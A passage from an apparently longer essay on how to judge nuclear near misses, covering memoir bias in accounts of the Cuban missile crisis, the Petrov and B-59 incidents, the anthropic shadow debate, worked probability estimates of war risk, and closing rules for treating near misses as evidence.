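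*Thirteen Days*, Robert Kennedy's memoir of the Cuban missile crisis, presents him as an early moral opponent of a surprise attack, though on the first day he had suggested staging a pretext for war. Sheldon Stern, a former historian at the Kennedy Library, compared the book with recordings of the meetings and concluded that Kennedy had been one of the more hawkish advisers for much of the crisis. The book also obscured the bargain over the missiles in Turkey. Theodore Sorensen, who edited it, admitted at a conference in Moscow in 1989 that he had cut an explicit account of the bargain.

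The recordings are much better evidence than the book, but they are not neutral either. President Kennedy controlled the tape recorder and knew when it was running, while most of his advisers did not know it existed. The recordings also miss conversations held elsewhere, including Robert Kennedy's meeting with the Soviet ambassador.

Petrov's story became famous without a political campaign behind it. The Soviet military kept the false alarm secret, and the public learned of it only in the 1990s, after a retired general, Yuri Votintsev, described it in his memoirs. Western journalists then interviewed Petrov, and a peace group honoured him at the United Nations in New York in 2006. A film about him, *The Man Who Saved the World*, came out in 2014, though Petrov apparently never claimed to have saved the world.

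The Petrov story is easy to remember because it is about one man making one choice on one night. Podvig's argument that nobody would have fired because of that alarm is harder to dramatize, since it depends on command posts and preliminary orders. The popular account of Vasili Arkhipov also centers on one man's choice.

The Soviet Union's remedy was to watch the missile fields from a second angle, which would help whoever was on duty. A story about a lone hero instead makes safety seem to depend on finding the right person.

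### Incidents that nobody hears about

Famous near misses are a poor guide to how often near misses happen, because they leave out secret and dull incidents. The B-59 incident is missing even from the submarine commanders' report. The Soviet Union apparently had a training-tape accident in the 1970s, like the American one of 1979, but hardly any details are public.

The missing incidents can distort a judgement in either direction. Someone who had heard only of the four American alarms that went to more senior officers in 1979 and early 1980 would greatly underestimate how often alarms occurred, and so think the system was more reliable than it was. They would also think that every alarm went that far, when fewer than 3 per cent did, and so overestimate how dangerous each alarm was.

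### The anthropic shadow

The worst outcomes are missing from history because of the observation selection effect that came up in the collider debate: they leave nobody to write it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that this makes people underestimate catastrophic risks. ("Anthropic" here refers to reasoning from the existence of observers, not to the AI company.)

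Imagine two groups of a million planets like Earth, each of which goes through ten crises. In the first group, every crisis has a 1 per cent chance of destroying all life on the planet. In the second the chance is 50 per cent. Then:

survivors in the first group = 1,000,000 × 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 904,000 planets

survivors in the second group = 1,000,000 × 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 977 planets

Suppose many planets each go through ten crises that could destroy them. Historians on every surviving planet would find the same record of ten crises and no destruction, so it seems they could not use that record to judge how dangerous the crises were. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for events that would certainly kill everyone.

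They also consider disasters that people sometimes survive. Let P be the chance of such a disaster in a given period, and Q the chance that humanity survives if it happens. Among the histories that still have people in them, the share that include a disaster is:

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

Their example is a huge volcanic eruption that has a 0.5 chance of happening in any million years (P) and that life has a 0.1 chance of surviving (Q). Out of 1,000 planets, 500 have no eruption and 500 have one, but life survives on only 50 of the planets that have one. So 50 of the 550 living planets, or 1 in 11, have an eruption in their past. Survivors who took 1 in 11 as the true chance of an eruption would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5.

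Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, objects that this ignores the evidence that survival provides. In the example of the two groups, a planet in the first is about 926 times as likely to survive as one in the second. A historian who began with no idea which group the planet belonged to should be almost sure, given that it survived, that it belongs to the first.

The same objection applies to disasters that people sometimes survive. Suppose the geological record covers 11 periods of a million years each and shows one eruption. The table compares two possible values for the chance of an eruption in each period, again assuming a 10 per cent chance that people survive an eruption.

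| What the survivors learn | How likely this is if the chance is 1 in 2 | How likely this is if the chance is 1 in 11 | Value it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life survived all 11 periods | 0.14% | 39% | 1 in 11, by 281 to 1 |
| Given survival, exactly one period had an eruption | 39% | 9.9% | 1 in 2, by 3.9 to 1 |
| Both | 0.05% | 3.9% | 1 in 11, by 72 to 1 |

Thomas thinks that Ćirković and colleagues focus on the effect in the second row and neglect the one in the first. With both effects included, the best estimate is the frequency that survivors observe.

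Thomas also imagines a Martian, Jill, who was never in danger and could have watched life on Earth end. Jill can treat Earth's long survival as ordinary evidence that deadly eruptions are rare. Someone on Earth who knows the same facts should reach the same conclusion, even though they could never have seen life on Earth end.

Thomas admits that philosophers disagree about how to reason when a chance event also determines how many observers exist. In *A Pin and a Balloon*, written before Thomas's work, Turchin (2022) treated the shadow as real but thought that in most plausible cases it would shorten Earth's expected habitable future by a factor of only 10 to 100. Thomas's objection is more convincing than Turchin's view, because evidence does not become weaker just because the opposite evidence would have been impossible to collect. If it is right, the safety case for the Brookhaven collider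 did not contain the mistake that Tegmark and Bostrom claimed to find.

The anthropic shadow would in any case explain little about nuclear war. One reader points out in the online discussion *Nuclear war anthropics* that many people would probably survive such a war and could record it.

### The odds of war in 1962

The Strategy Bridge's *The Importance of Presidential Decision Making* quotes Allison as saying that Kennedy put the chance of war during the missile crisis at "between 1 in 3 and even". McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, later put it far lower. Allison thinks that what historians have learned since, especially about the Soviet battlefield warheads, gives no reason to lower Kennedy's figure.

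According to Sorensen's 1965 biography, Kennedy gave his figure after the crisis. He may have remembered less danger than he had felt, as the participants in the Nixon study probably would have. But Kennedy and Sorensen had a reason to stress the danger, since a narrower escape made Kennedy's handling of the crisis more impressive. The figure is for the chance of war, and not every war with the Soviet Union would have become a general nuclear war.

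Peace in 1962 does little to settle the disagreement. Suppose a historian begins by thinking it equally likely that the true chance of war was 1 per cent or 50 per cent. Peace was 99 per cent likely in the first case and 50 per cent likely in the second, so after learning that there was no war:

P(the chance was 1%) = 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.50) ≈ 66%

Fischhoff wrote that nobody could disprove either 7 per cent or 98.6 per cent as an estimate of the chance of nuclear war in the 1960s. Only an estimate of 100 per cent was certainly wrong. The historian should lean towards 7 per cent but still take 98.6 per cent seriously.

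Several near misses together are more informative. In a 2021 conversation quoted in *Nuclear war anthropics*, the podcast host Julia Galef said she would have given many Cold War near misses about a 25 per cent chance of ending in nuclear war, but that together these estimates made peace look very surprising. If ten independent near misses each carried that risk, the chance of avoiding war would be 0.75¹⁰, or less than 6 per cent. Toby Ord replied that such a result suggests something is wrong with the estimates. That is the natural conclusion, but it applies only to their average, since nine of the ten near misses could have been almost harmless and the other as dangerous as Kennedy thought.

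Breaking an estimate into steps makes it easier to dispute, because a critic can object to one number and say why. For B-59, someone might guess, for illustration, a 10 per cent chance that the crew would have fired the torpedo, an 80 per cent chance that the United States would then have used nuclear weapons, and a 50 per cent chance that the fighting would then have spread to a general war. Multiplying these gives a 4 per cent chance of general war.

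Engineers estimate the risk of reactor accidents in a similar way. But Hellman, a Stanford engineer who has studied the risk of nuclear war, notes that a cooling pump either works or fails, whereas crises come in many degrees of severity. A captain who calls for a torpedo in anger and then calms down has not clearly passed or failed any step.

### Luck and control

The political scientist Benoît Pelopidas argues that people mistake luck for control. In *The unbearable lightness of luck* (2017), he argues that overconfidence in the control of nuclear weapons is itself a danger. He uses French archives to show how one nuclear power's interpretation of the Cuban crisis changed, and disputes the assumption that nuclear weapons automatically frighten leaders into caution. In *Power, luck, and scholarly responsibility at the end of the world(s)* (2020), he adds that nuclear scholarship has a "survivability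 bias".

According to CIVICA's *Benoit Pelopidas on nuclear weapons futures*, Pelopidas tests claims of perfect control by first separating the cases in which control can explain why no weapon exploded from those in which something else had to go right. He then looks in archives and interviews for evidence of what that was. CORDIS's *The nuclear gamble*, a European Union summary of the project, mentions technical failures and breaches of protocol that averted catastrophe. If Ryurik Ketov's account of B-59 is right, an officer who happened to get stuck on a stairway helped to delay a dive and perhaps the arming of a torpedo.

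Layered safeguards also help explain why these false alarms did not lead to war, so the cases do not support the idea that only luck prevented it. The American officers who checked their sensors in 1979 and 1980 were following a practised routine, and a different crew would probably have done the same. Petrov was on duty by chance in 1983, but the Soviet plan for retaliation did not depend on which officer was there.

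Pelopidas's argument is strongest for Cuba in October 1962, when fewer safeguards could have kept a local commander's mistake from causing an explosion. It is weaker for the computer alarms, although some of the safeguards in those cases may have worked only because the alarms came in peacetime.

Luck that helped prevent one disaster may not recur, so counting it as a safeguard can understate the risk in the next crisis. If three independent barriers each had a 10 per cent chance of failing, and all three had to fail for disaster to occur, the chance of disaster was 1 in 1,000. If two of those barriers were accidents that nobody could repeat, the next crisis may have only the third, and the chance of disaster would then be 1 in 10.

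### Rules for using a near miss as evidence

1. Give the facts available at each stage to people who do not know the case, and ask what they expect to happen. Telling informed readers to ignore the ending does not work well, as Fischhoff's second experiment showed.
2. Put a date on every account and ask what the witness stood to gain. A log or recording made that day should usually count for more than a memoir, but someone also chose what to record.
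3. Compare the case with ordinary incidents from the same records, such as the other alarms in the same year, before using it to estimate how often such things happen.
4. For each thing that prevented disaster, find out whether anyone had designed it to do so and whether it would work with different people on duty.
5. Say exactly what the odds refer to. The firing of one nuclear torpedo and a general nuclear war are different events, and their chances may differ greatly.
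6. Imagine that the same decision had ended badly. If Khrushchev had used the days of the blockade to prepare his missiles and then fired them, many people would now cite Kennedy's patience as a fatal delay. A lesson about how to decide should depend on what Kennedy could have known at the time, and so should be the same whichever way the crisis ended.
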